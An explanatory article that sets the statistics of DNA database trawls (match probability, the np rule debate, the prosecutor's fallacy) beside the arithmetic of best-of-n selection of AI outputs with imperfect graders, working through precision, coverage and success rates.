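# DNA database searches and best-of-n selection with imperfect graders

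## A DNA database search and best-of-n selection side by side

A DNA database search compares DNA left at a crime scene with the records of thousands or millions of people to look for a match. Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from an AI model. The model writes n candidate answers to the same question, and a grader, which may be a set of software tests or a second AI model, picks the one to keep. Both methods use a test that sometimes errs to select one member of a large pool, and someone must then decide how far to trust the choice. Statisticians and lawyers have argued about the DNA version since the early 1990s. The AI version is newer, and its tests can err far more often.

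### DNA profiles and the match probability

A DNA profile is a short list of numbers. To get it, laboratories look at a few places in the genome, called loci, where a short run of DNA letters repeats, and count the repeats. The counts vary a good deal from person to person. Everyone has two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so each locus gives two numbers. According to the Royal Society's *Forensic DNA analysis* (2025), a primer for judges, laboratories in England and Wales now examine 16 loci and those in Scotland 23, along with a marker for sex. A full profile in England and Wales therefore has 32 numbers and an XX or XY. Two profiles match if they agree at every locus the laboratory compared.

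A match does not prove that the suspect is the source, the person who left the crime sample. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US federal judges, lists three other explanations. The laboratory may have swapped or contaminated samples, a close relative with the same profile may have left the DNA, or an unrelated person may happen to share the profile. The chance that a relative matches falls sharply as the laboratory tests more loci. At only four loci, with variants that each occur in a tenth of the population, an untested brother has about a 1 in 380 chance of matching and an uncle about 1 in 100,000.

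A person who is the source of the DNA may also be innocent. Kaye describes a homeless man whose DNA was found on the fingernails of a murdered millionaire. The man had been in hospital at the time of the killing. Paramedics had treated him three hours before they clipped a pulse oximeter to the victim's finger, and the police and prosecutors concluded that the paramedics had probably carried his DNA to the victim.

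The match probability, p, covers only coincidence. It is the chance that a person unrelated to the source has the matching profile. Forensic scientists can't count how many people have a rare profile, so they estimate from population samples how common each variant is, combine the two variants at each locus, and multiply across loci. If 10% of the copies of a locus carry one variant and 50% carry another, then 2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10%, of people should have that pair. Ten loci with pairs that common would give a p of 1 in 10 billion. This calculation assumes that the loci vary independently and that people choose partners without regard to these markers, which is only roughly true. Partly for that reason, UK practice is never to report a p smaller than 1 in a billion.

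Kaye describes a check of this arithmetic on the New Zealand database, which then held 10,907 profiles of six loci each. Researchers compared every profile with every other, about 59 million pairs. With a theoretical p of about 1 in 50 million, they could expect roughly one match, and they found ten. Eight were pairs of twins or brothers, and one was a man who had given a second sample under a false identity. That left one match between two apparently unrelated people, close to what the theory predicts. The result supports the theoretical p for unrelated people, but p does not account for the relatives and duplicate sample that produced the other nine matches.

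### Trawls and confirmation cases

Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, distinguish two ways police can arrive at a match, which they call confirmation cases and trawls. In a confirmation case, other evidence points to the suspect before anyone compares the DNA. For example, a witness has identified him, or a trail of blood leads to his door. In a trawl, the police have a crime sample but no suspect, so they run the sample against a whole database. The match itself makes someone a suspect, and further evidence may or may not follow. Donnelly and Friedman regard the two as ends of a continuum, since real investigations often begin with a little evidence against a number of people.

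Trawls have grown much larger since they wrote. The English database held about 360,000 profiles in October 1998. In June 2019 the US national database held 13.9 million profiles of convicted offenders and 3.6 million of arrestees, according to the National Institute of Justice's *DNA Database Hits*. By December 2025 the part of it that covers detainees, most of them in immigration custody, had passed 3.34 million profiles. That was over 17% of the roughly 20 million offender records that police search, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. More comparisons create more chances for a coincidental match, and in 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended multiplying p by n, the number of profiles searched. Statisticians have disputed that rule ever since.

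### Bayes' rule, and what p does not say

To get from a match to the chance that the suspect is the source takes one more ingredient, which is how likely he was to be the source before the DNA came in. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For a DNA match, the hypothesis is that the suspect is the source of the sample, and the rival is that some unrelated person is. The source is practically certain to match if the sample is good, and an unrelated person matches with probability p, so the likelihood ratio is 1/p.

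*Evaluating DNA evidence* (Balding 2016), a set of course notes, applies the rule to an imaginary island with 101 inhabitants, all equally under suspicion for a crime. The culprit has a trait that 1 person in 100 has, and the only islander anybody has checked has it too. Before the check, the odds that this islander was the culprit were 1 to 100. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/100, which is 100, and multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, an even chance. Counting people gives the same answer, because one would expect about one of the other 100 islanders to have the trait, which makes two candidates.

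The size of the island matters as much as the rarity of the trait. If p is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, but there are a million other possible culprits and nothing else to separate them, the odds are again even. If p is 1 in a billion, the odds with the same million others are 1,000 to 1.

A common mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, is to ignore the prior odds and read p as the probability that the suspect is innocent, or that he is not the source. The match probability p is the probability of a match if he is not the source, but the jury needs the probability that he is not the source given the match. In the trial that led to the US Supreme Court case *McDaniel v. Brown*, p was 1 in 3,000,000. A DNA analyst, prompted by the prosecution, suggested that this implied a 0.000033 probability that the defendant was not the source. (The number is 1 in 3,000,000 written as a percentage.)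 In 2010 the Court called this inference "faulty reasoning". Judges make the same mistake. Kaye quotes a 2014 federal appeals opinion that put the chance that DNA "came from someone else" at 1 in 7.663 quadrillion.

Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, imagines a city of two million people in which a thief had red hair and brown eyes. Two hundred residents, or 1 in 10,000, fit that description, and the police charge one of them. On the description alone, the chance that he did it is 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, because all 200 fit equally well. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy reads 1 in 10,000 as the chance that he is innocent, and so is almost sure of his guilt. In terms of odds, as Cuellar puts it, this means treating the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which is right only if the prior odds were even.

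Defence lawyers can make a different error. If p is 1 in a million, we would expect three or four people in a metropolitan area of 3.6 million to have the profile, and counsel may argue that the match is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Kaye replies that when there is other evidence against the defendant, those 3.6 million people were never equally likely suspects. Both errors come from mishandling the prior odds.

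### Best-of-n and its graders

An AI model that answers the same question twice will often give two different answers, because it picks its words partly at random. Best-of-n selection makes use of this variation. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses a form in which one model, the generator, independently produces n responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, scores each response, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Developers typically train the reward model on pairs of responses, with the better one in each pair labelled, until it produces a number that stands in for quality. They use a reward model because most requests have no definitive check. For example, no program can determine whether a letter of condolence is good.

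Some tasks allow a more direct check. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They accept a wrong program if no test exercises its fault, and they can reject a correct one if they require a detail that the task left open. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof and is about as reliable as a grader can be, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. An AI judge is a language model instructed to assess the candidates. AI judges are flexible and cheap to run, but a plausible wrong answer can fool many of them at once. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Another option is to use no separate grader and select the answer that the most candidates agree on.

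A grader that only accepts or rejects candidates does not determine which one to submit when several pass. In Iyengar's analysis, the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if none passes. A grader that gives scores can work the same way if its user sets a threshold and counts every score above it as a pass.

Three numbers describe such a set-up on a given task:

- The share correct, b, is the fraction of the generator's candidates that are correct.
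- The true-pass rate, t, is the chance that the grader accepts a correct candidate.
- The false-pass rate, f, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

If b = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, then 20 of 100 candidates are correct and 80 are wrong. On average, 18 of the correct candidates and 4 of the wrong ones pass. The precision, the fraction of passing candidates that are correct, is then 18/22, or about 82%.

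The words "on a given task" matter because averages of b mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved an average problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time in Iyengar's data. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The chance that at least one of the n candidates is correct is called the coverage. High coverage does not guarantee a good final answer, because the selection can miss the correct candidates. With enough attempts, the same model reached 98% coverage on MATH, but picking the most common answer got only about 43% right.

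Best-of-n is now routine. Iyengar's October 2026 experiments with it cover mathematics, science questions, programming problems and repairs to real software, with 26 models, 175 agent systems and six kinds of grader. In the repair tasks, each candidate is a patch, a proposed change to the code, and the grader selects the patch to submit. Training can also involve drawing many candidates. Sriraman and Block point out that current reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a reward signal strengthens what worked, relies on many parallel attempts to estimate that signal. Developers can also use the candidates that pass as training data.

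### How the terms correspond

The parallel below is an inference from the arithmetic the two procedures share. None of the forensic works or AI papers cited above draws it.

| DNA database search | Best-of-n selection |
|---|---|
| Profile in the database | Candidate |
| Match with the crime sample | Pass |
| Number of profiles searched, n | Number of candidates, n |
| Chance that an unrelated person who is not the source matches, p | Chance that the grader accepts a wrong candidate, f |
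| Chance that the source matches, close to 1 | Chance that the grader accepts a correct candidate, t |
| Chance, before the DNA comparison, that a given person is the source | Share correct, b |
| Likelihood ratio of a match, 1/p | Likelihood ratio of a pass, t/f |

The row for p and f pairs quantities that are only roughly equivalent, because a false-pass rate covers every way a wrong candidate can pass, while p covers only coincidence and leaves out laboratory error. Laboratory error can easily be more likely than coincidence. The Royal Society puts the rate at which laboratories mishandle crime samples or their records at less than 1 in 5,000 for submissions to the UK database, and expects fewer errors in cases that reach court because those get further checks. Not every such error produces a false match, but even a much lower rate would be far higher than a p of 1 in a billion. Balding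 therefore adds the chance of a false match through error to the chance of a coincidental match, and that sum is the better counterpart of f.

The literature also uses letters inconsistently. Iyengar writes p for the share correct, τ for the true-pass rate and N for the number of candidates. N is the number of other possible culprits in Balding's notes and the size of the database in Kaye's chapter. Donnelly and Friedman write R for 1/p and D + 1 for the number of profiles. The symbols in the table replace all of these.

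Even when written in the same notation, the two procedures differ in three ways. First, a crime sample from one person has exactly one source, whereas a pool of candidates may hold many correct answers or none. Second, comparing good DNA samples gives a match or a non-match, but many graders give a score, and the best-of-n user often keeps the top-scoring candidate without checking whether its score is high enough. Third, a generator's developers may have trained it to score well on the same grader that is now used to select among its outputs, whereas no DNA profile in a police database has adapted to the laboratory's test.

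## How statisticians disagree about a match found by searching

Suppose that 10 million people could have left a crime sample and each is equally likely to have done so. The police have no suspect, so they compare the sample with the 100,000 profiles in a database, and exactly one person matches. The match probability p is 1 in a million. A good sample gives a much smaller p, but a degraded one may give results at only a few loci.

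Experts have taken three positions on what a jury should hear about such a match. In 1992 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that the jury hear nothing about it and that the police use it only as a lead. In 1996 a second committee recommended the np rule, under which an expert multiplies 1 in a million by 100,000 and reports 1 in 10. In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (1996), Balding and Donnelly argued that the right figure is still 1 in a million and that the search makes the match slightly stronger evidence than it would be in a confirmation case.

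The np rule and Balding and Donnelly's answer differ by a factor of n, which is about 20 million for a search of all US offender records. Critics of the np rule accept its arithmetic but object to the hypothesis its supporters chose to test.

### Reasons to discount the match

The 1992 committee worried that a large enough search will turn up a match even if the source is not in the database. In its example, 1 person in 10,000 has the profile, so a search of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of finding a coincidental match. The committee reasoned that police who search a database test many hypotheses, rather than the single one they test when they start with a suspect. Scientists have the same concern when they refuse to test a hypothesis on the data that gave them the idea.

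The committee therefore wanted the laboratory to test extra loci after a trawl, and the expert to report the match probability for those loci alone. In Donnelly and Friedman's example, a trawl of 100,000 profiles finds one match at loci where p is 1 in 10 million, and the suspect then also matches at further loci where p is 1 in a million. If the two sets of loci are independent, an unrelated person would match at all of them with probability 1 in 10 trillion. The jury would hear only the 1 in a million figure. That figure needs no correction for the search, because the laboratory ran the second test on one man it had already picked out. But it leaves out the 1 in 10 million match, which is strong evidence. And if the crime sample is too small for a second test, the prosecution has no DNA evidence to present under this rule.

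Under the np rule, the expert in this example could use every locus and would report 1 in 100 million. The 1996 committee justified the multiplication with an analogy to coin tosses. Getting 20 heads in 20 tosses is strong evidence that the coins are biased, because fair coins would do it only about once in a million attempts. But if someone repeats the 20 tosses a million times with fair coins, there is a better than even chance that at least one attempt gives 20 heads. The committee compared a database search to the repeated experiment, with each profile counting as one attempt.

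If the source is not in the database, the chance that at least one of n people matches is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When np is small, this is slightly below np. For 100,000 profiles and a p of 1 in a million, the exact chance is 9.5% and np is 10%.

*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022) describes a card trick that appeals to the same intuition. A magician puts one card face down, asks a spectator to name any card, and turns over the one the spectator named. The audience is impressed because the chance of this was 1 in 52. They would not be impressed if the magician had waited for the spectator to say "ten of diamonds" and then searched the deck for it. The intuition is sound for judging the magician's powers, which is what the audience is doing. If they only wanted to know whether the card on the table was the ten of diamonds, they would have no reason to mind that the magician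 had searched for it.

Anders Stockmarr, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, rejected the coin argument in a 1999 *Biometrics* paper but reached the same number another way. He compared the hypothesis that the source is in the database with the hypothesis that the source is outside it. The evidence is that exactly one of the n profiles matches.

- If the source is in the database, he or she certainly matches, and the other n − 1 people all fail to match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
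- If the source is outside it, any one of the n people could be the single coincidental match, so the probability is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(np), or 10 in the example. This ratio is exact, although np only approximates the chance in the coin argument.

Stockmarr asked whether the source was in the database, instead of whether the suspect was the source, because anyone could have stated the database hypothesis before the search began. No evidence pointed to the man who matched until the search found him, so the search supplied both the hypothesis that he was the source and the evidence for it.

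### Reasons to keep 1/p

Balding and Donnelly argue that a court is trying one person, and the DNA bears on whether that person is the source. The likelihood ratio for his match is 1/p, as in a confirmation case, because testing other people does not change how likely his own profile is to match. The chance that at least one person in the database would match is irrelevant because, as they put it, the people in the database "are not collectively on trial".

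Balding and Donnelly had already conceded Stockmarr's later point in 1996. They wrote that if everyone in the database is equally likely beforehand to be the source, the likelihood ratio for "the source is in the database" is n times smaller than the ratio for "the matching person is the source", where n is the number of people in the database. Donnelly and Friedman also accept Stockmarr's calculation but say it addresses the wrong question.

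One objection is that nobody suspected this man until he matched. Donnelly and Friedman reply that before the search he was a possible source, like everyone else the police had not ruled out. An investigator could have assigned that possibility a probability, though a tiny one. The lack of earlier suspicion therefore belongs in the prior odds, and reducing the likelihood ratio as well would count it twice. Pawitan answers the objection more directly by listing all the hypotheses in advance. There is one hypothesis for each person in the database, that he or she is the source, and one more that nobody in the database is the source. The search then rules out everyone who fails to match. The two remaining hypotheses are that the matching man is the source and that the source is outside the database, and the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1/p.

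Donnelly and Friedman also change the coin experiment. Someone drops one biased coin into a piggy bank full of ordinary coins that look the same. A tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time and the rest land heads about half the time. This is good evidence that the coin that always landed heads is the biased one, and the ordinary results from the other coins make it slightly stronger. In the committee's version, there may be no biased coin. That difference matters for DNA, because somebody did leave the crime sample. The lecture slides *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* give this as a reason why the usual correction for testing many hypotheses does not apply to a trawl, since everyone knows in advance that one of the hypotheses is true.

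The slight strengthening comes from the people who do not match. Each of them was a possible source, and with each one gone the remaining possibilities become a little more likely, including the suspect. Balding and Donnelly show that, if a true source never fails to match, this multiplies 1/p by 1 divided by the chance that the source is outside the database, supposing that the suspect is not the source. In the example that chance is 99%, so the likelihood ratio rises from 1 million to about 1.01 million. Donnelly and Friedman write the same result as

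likelihood ratio = 1/p × [1 + m(n − 1)/u]

where u is the number of possible sources whom nobody has tested, and m is how many times more likely a person in the database was to be the source than a person outside it. Databases mostly hold people with criminal records, so m may well be above 1. If it were 10, the likelihood ratio in the example would be about 1.1 million. Balding and Donnelly mention another small effect, which is that 99,999 non-matches are also a little extra evidence that the profile is rare.

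Their best-known test case is a database that contains every person on earth. If exactly one person in it matches, and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person is the source. But the search was certain to find a match, because the source is in the database. Anyone who discounts a match because the search was likely to find one would have to call this match worthless. The formula above gives the sensible answer, since u is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. The same is true of a small database if it includes every possible source, as when the source must be one of a ship's crew and the police test them all.

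The 1996 committee agreed that a search of the whole population would be conclusive, and advised experts to take this into account when a database covers much of the population. Donnelly and Friedman point out that the committee did not explain how to do so. The product np grows with the database, so an expert who follows the committee's rule reports ever weaker evidence until, at some unspecified size, the evidence becomes conclusive.

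Balding and Donnelly also ask whether the order of events should matter. In one case, a shaky eyewitness identifies a man, and a DNA test then shows that he matches. In another, a trawl finds the man first, and the police then find the same eyewitness. Both juries hear the same testimony and the same DNA result, so it is hard to see why their conclusions should differ. If anything, the second jury has slightly more evidence, because the trawl has excluded other people.

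This argument depends on the eyewitness being equally reliable in both cases, and Balding and Donnelly say they assume the two kinds of evidence are independent. In practice they may not be. Donnelly and Friedman note that officers who already have a DNA match may steer a witness, or read too much into weak evidence, because they think they have found the culprit. That is a good reason to trust the eyewitness less in the second case, but it does not weaken the DNA match.

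The np rule has odd results in smaller cases too. Suppose the police already suspect a man, test him, and find that he matches with a p of 1 in a million. As a precaution, they then compare the sample with 99,999 other profiles, and nobody else matches. They have the same evidence against him as before and fewer alternative suspects. But if an expert applies the np rule to all 100,000 comparisons, the reported figure goes from 1 in a million to 1 in 10. A defence lawyer could ask for the extra search and then argue that finding nobody else had weakened the case. A supporter of the rule could answer that it applies only to people whom nobody suspected before the DNA test. Donnelly and Friedman reply that suspicion comes in degrees, and that there is no principled threshold at which the evidence suddenly becomes 100,000 times weaker.

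The strangest case is a database of more than 1/p people. Suppose 1 million of the 10 million possible sources are in the database and p is 1 in 100,000. A search should turn up about ten coincidental matches, but it finds only one match. Stockmarr's likelihood ratio is then 1/10, which is evidence that the source is *not* in the database. The man who matched could not cite this in his own defence, because the probability that he is the source has risen from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 91. The probability that the source is in the database has fallen from 1 in 10 to the same 1 in 91, because the search has cleared everyone else in it, and they accounted for nearly all of the original 1 in 10.

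These examples make it hard to defend 1/(np) as a measure of how strongly a match points to the suspect, but they do not show that 1/p is all a jury needs. Balding and Donnelly say that the whole case against a suspect may be much weaker after a trawl, because the other evidence may be slight or may favour him. Donnelly and Friedman give the English rape case *R v Adams* as an example. Apart from the DNA match, the prosecution could show little more than that Adams lived and worked in the area. The victim did not pick him out of a line-up and said that he looked about twenty years older than her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi.

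### Two routes to the same odds

In *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy and the two-stain problem*, Meester and Sjerps (2003) proposed resolving the conflict by comparing posterior odds instead of likelihood ratios. Donnelly and Friedman had already noticed that both sides get the same posterior odds when everyone is equally likely beforehand to be the source. Storvik and Egeland (2007) returned to the problem in *The DNA database search controversy revisited: bridging the Bayesian-Frequentist gap*.

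The example of 10 million possible sources shows how this happens. Stockmarr's method starts with the odds that the source is in the database. Before the search, these are 1 to 99, because 100,000 of the possible sources are in the database and 9.9 million are outside it. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio, 1/(np), which is 10, gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, or 1 to 9.9.

Balding and Donnelly calculate the odds that the suspect himself is the source. Before the search, he is one of 10 million people, so the prior odds are about 1 to 10 million. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01 million, which makes the posterior odds about 1 to 9.9 again, so the probability that he is the source is about 9% by either method. Counting the people expected to match gives the same answer. Of the 9.9 million untested people, about 9.9 should have the profile by coincidence, so the suspect is one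 of about 10.9 candidates.

The two routes must agree because, once the search has excluded everyone else in the database, "the source is in the database" and "the suspect is the source" are equivalent. Before the search, the first was 100,000 times more probable than the second. Stockmarr's prior odds are therefore much higher than Balding and Donnelly's, and his likelihood ratio is correspondingly lower. His approach also works for a database of everyone on earth if he includes the prior odds, because the source is certain to be in that database even before the search.

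A likelihood ratio can change with the wording of the hypothesis even when there is no database. Sjerps (2008), in *Forensic Statistics*, describes a crime with two perpetrators, who may have left two bloodstains. The match probability is 1 in a million for stain A and 1 in 100 for stain B, and a suspect matches stain A. The likelihood ratio is about a million for the hypothesis that he left stain A. If he was equally likely beforehand to have left either stain, it is about half a million for the hypothesis that he left one of the two. But the second hypothesis was also twice as likely beforehand as the first, so the posterior odds are the same.

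The danger lies in combining the prior odds for one hypothesis with the likelihood ratio for the other. In the example of 10 million possible sources, the four combinations are:

| | Likelihood ratio for the database: 10 | Likelihood ratio for the suspect: about 1.01 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior odds for the database: 1 to 99** | 1 to 9.9 (correct) | About 10,000 to 1 |
| **Prior odds for the suspect: about 1 to 10 million** | About 1 to 1 million | 1 to 9.9 (correct) |

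Donnelly and Friedman's main practical objection to the np rule concerns the combination at the bottom left. Jurors think about the defendant because he is the person on trial. If an expert gives them a likelihood ratio for the database, they will apply it to him and treat the match as far weaker evidence than it is.

Pawitan's paper contains the opposite mix-up. Pawitan derives 1/p for the matching man, then multiplies it by the prior odds that the source is in the database, on the grounds that "this man is the source" and "the source is in the database" are equivalent hypotheses. They are equivalent only after the search. The prior odds that go with exactly 1/p compare this one man with the 9.9 million people outside the database. In this example, Pawitan's formula would give odds of about 10,000 to 1 that the man is the source, when the correct odds are about 1 to 9.9.

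The 9.5% figure behind the coin argument is the chance of at least one match if the source is not in the database. Subtracting it from 100% to conclude that the suspect is the source with a probability of 90.5% is the prosecutor's fallacy again. The correct probability is about 9%, which is close to 9.5% only by accident. If only 200,000 people could have left the sample, with 100,000 of them in the database, the chance of a coincidental match would still be 9.5%, but the suspect would be the source with a probability of about 91%.

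The lecture slides on speaker recognition use a more extreme case, with 1 million and one possible culprits, all but one of whom are in the database. If p is 1 in a million, np is 1, and Stockmarr's likelihood ratio is also 1, so the search doesn't change the odds that the source is in the database. But the source was already almost certain to be there, at odds of a million to one, and now only one person in the database can be the source, so the odds that he is the source are a million to one.

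*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proposes a different reconciliation, in which each side is right in its own setting. According to the paper, Balding is right about DNA, where p is so small that hardly anyone matches by coincidence, and Stockmarr is right about mass surveillance, where a weak test applied to a large population flags many innocent people. The paper is right that most people flagged by such a system are innocent. But its own formula fits Balding's position in both settings, because the likelihood ratio of a match stays the same as the population grows and only the prior odds fall.

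### Which likelihood ratio to report

Even if both routes are correct, an expert has to choose which number to report. Meester and Slooten (2020), in *DNA database matches*, regard the mathematics as settled and the choice as practical. They find 1/p more natural for some searches and 1/(np) more sensible for others. They argue that the choice depends on what question the police asked, whether they already had a suspect, and whether the person evaluating the match knows anything about the individual who matched. They also consider which likelihood ratio is closer to the posterior odds, given the other information in the case.

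It matters how close a likelihood ratio is to the posterior odds because people often mistake the ratio for the odds that the suspect is the source. In the example, those odds are about 1 to 9.9. Misreading a likelihood ratio of 10 in this way would overstate them by a factor of 99, while misreading a ratio of 1 million would overstate them by a factor of nearly 10 million. Other evidence can make 1 million the closer figure. Suppose the police later rule out everyone except the suspect and one untested person, and only the DNA evidence distinguishes the two. The odds that the suspect is the source are then a million to one, exactly 1/p, and a report of 10 would be far too low.

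Whether 1/(np) is correct also depends on what the expert knows about the person who matched. Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, show that once the expert knows who it is, the likelihood ratio for "the source is in the database" depends on how likely that person was to be the source compared with everyone else in the database. It equals 1/(np) only if he was as likely as the average member. Suppose he lived next door to the crime scene, and so accounted for a tenth of the database's total prior probability instead of a hundred-thousandth; the likelihood ratio would then be 100,000 instead of 10. To calculate it, the expert would have to judge how suspicious the person's address is, which is normally the jury's job. Reporting 1/p avoids this, because it requires no judgement about anyone's prior probability as long as the comparison is with people outside the database.

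If the expert knows only that there was one match, and not who it was, 1/(np) is the right likelihood ratio whether or not everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source. Slooten and Meester connect this to a question a database manager might ask, which is how often a search that produces a single match has found the true source. The odds that it has are 1/(np) times the prior odds that the source is in the database.

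Enlarging a database can make a single match less likely to be the true source. Suppose that p is 1 in a million and that a database of 100,000 people has a 20% chance of containing the source. A single match is then the true source about 71% of the time. If the authorities add another 100,000 people who rarely commit crimes, the chance that the database contains the source might rise only to 21%, and the 71% would fall to about 57%. The larger database includes a few more of the people the police are looking for, but it also produces many more coincidental matches. Doubling the database would make a single match more likely to be the true source only if it more than doubled the odds that the database contains the source.

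The manager's question and the jury's question can have very different answers, even for the same match. One man who was the only match in a database search may live next door to the crime scene, while another may have been in prison at the time. The 71% is an average over such people, so applying it to either man would be a mistake.

Most specialists now side with Balding and Donnelly on the question a court asks. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, wrote that Stockmarr and the 1996 committee were wrong and that many statisticians in the field disagreed with them. Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni (2012), in *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*, wrote that the prevalent and best-supported view is that a search tends to strengthen the case against the person who matches, and they were concerned that some professional bodies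 had recently made recommendations that departed from it. Meester and Slooten (2020) agree that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent but are more sympathetic to 1/(np) on practical grounds.

Best-of-n selection involves a similar choice of question, although none of these authors discusses it. A developer may want to know how often the answers a system submits are correct, and can find out by averaging over many tasks. A user with one accepted answer wants to know whether that answer is correct. To judge this, the user needs the share of answers to that particular task that are correct and the likelihood ratio of a pass.

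## Working out what one pass is worth

Suppose a generator writes a correct program for a task once in 100 attempts, so b is 1%. The unit tests accept 90% of correct programs (t) and 1% of wrong ones (f). A developer draws 100 candidates, and the tests accept one of them. In practice nobody knows these rates exactly, and b is especially hard to know for a new task, but assuming all three are known makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

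### Three questions about one pool

Three different questions about this pool are easy to confuse:

- **Is this accepted candidate correct?** The chance is the precision, bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).
- **Does the pool hold a correct candidate?** Before grading, the chance is the coverage, 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.
- **Would a pool with nothing correct in it still produce a pass?** The chance is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to nf when nf is small.

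In the example, the prior odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio of a pass, t/f, is 90. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 90 to 99, slightly worse than even, which corresponds to a precision of 48%.

The number of candidates does not appear in that calculation. Someone who draws a single program and sees it pass should be 48% sure that it is correct, and so should someone who draws 100 and picks one of the passes at random. None of the AI papers makes the comparison, but this corresponds to the 1/p position on DNA, which holds that the search does not weaken the evidence against the person who matched. The result holds only if the candidates are independent attempts at the task, which Iyengar also assumes, and b is known. If b is unknown, a long run of rejections suggests that the task is hard, which makes a program that passes less likely to be correct.

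Coverage does rise with n, from 63% for 100 candidates to 99% for 500. AI researchers usually call it pass@k, with k for the number of attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a whole benchmark as the average of 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ over the tasks, each with its own b. Coverage is what a perfect grader would achieve, so no way of selecting from the pool can do better.

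The chance that a pool of 100 wrong programs produces at least one pass is also 63%, but only because b and f are equal in this example. The approximation nf gives 100%, which is much too high.

This formula is the counterpart of the np rule, and it has the same weakness as a guide to a single candidate, because it leaves out b, how often the generator is right. If the generator were right half the time, an accepted program would be correct 99% of the time. If it were right once in 10,000 attempts, an accepted program would be correct less than 1% of the time. In both cases, a pool of 100 wrong programs would produce at least one pass 63% of the time. The opposite mistake with a single candidate, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the 1% chance that a wrong program passes with the chance that a program that has passed is wrong, which is 52%.

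The 63% is useful to someone who plans to run the system on tasks the generator may be unable to solve. If the generator can't solve a task, the system will submit a wrong program 63% of the time instead of reporting that it found nothing. With 1,000 candidates, it will almost always submit a wrong program. To keep the chance below 5% with 100 candidates, the tests would have to accept fewer than about 1 in 2,000 wrong programs.

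Before the tests run, the chance that the pool holds a correct program equals the coverage, 63%. If exactly one program passes, that chance falls to 53%. A pool with no correct program produces exactly one pass 37% of the time, while a pool with at least one correct program does so only 24% of the time, because it often produces several passes. Meanwhile, the chance that the accepted program is correct rises from 1% to 48%. The two chances also moved in opposite directions in the DNA example with a database of a million people.

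The 53% and 48% figures differ because the tests may have rejected a correct program. The two corresponding figures for a database trawl would be equal if the source were certain to match.

### Why success stops at the precision

A developer also wants to know how often the whole procedure ends with a correct submission. Let s be the chance that any one candidate passes, whether it is correct or not:

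s = bt + (1 − b)f

In the example this is 0.9% + 0.99%, or 1.89%. All n candidates fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, and in that case the system submits nothing. Otherwise it submits one of the passes at random, and that candidate is correct with probability bt/s, which is the precision. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar proved in October 2026:

success = (bt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

For 100 candidates, this is 48% of 85%, or 41%. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches the precision.

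| Candidates | Coverage | At least one pass | Correct submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 17% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 85% | 41% |
| 200 | 87% | 98% | 47% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | 48% |

With 100 candidates, the system fails in 59% of runs. In 15% of runs, no candidate passes. In 23%, the system submits a wrong program from a pool with no correct one, and in 21% it submits a wrong program even though the pool contains a correct one. With enough candidates, nearly every pool contains a correct program and produces a pass. The system then fails in 52% of runs, almost always because it picks a wrong program when a correct one is available.

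In his own proof, Iyengar instead assigns each candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and submits the earliest one that passes, which is equivalent to choosing a pass at random. The probability that a given candidate is correct and passes is bt. If it arrives at time u, the probability that no other passing candidate arrives earlier is (1 − su)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying these probabilities, adding over the n candidates and integrating over u gives the same formula. This method also works when the candidates come from several generators whose passes have different precisions.

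The proof shows that a system can stop at the first pass without losing accuracy, since later passes are no more likely to be correct. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find that a system that draws until something passes needs 1/s draws on average, which is 53 in the example. In Iyengar's simulations on competition programming problems, stopping at the first pass succeeded about as often as drawing the full budget, and cost 5 to 25% less.

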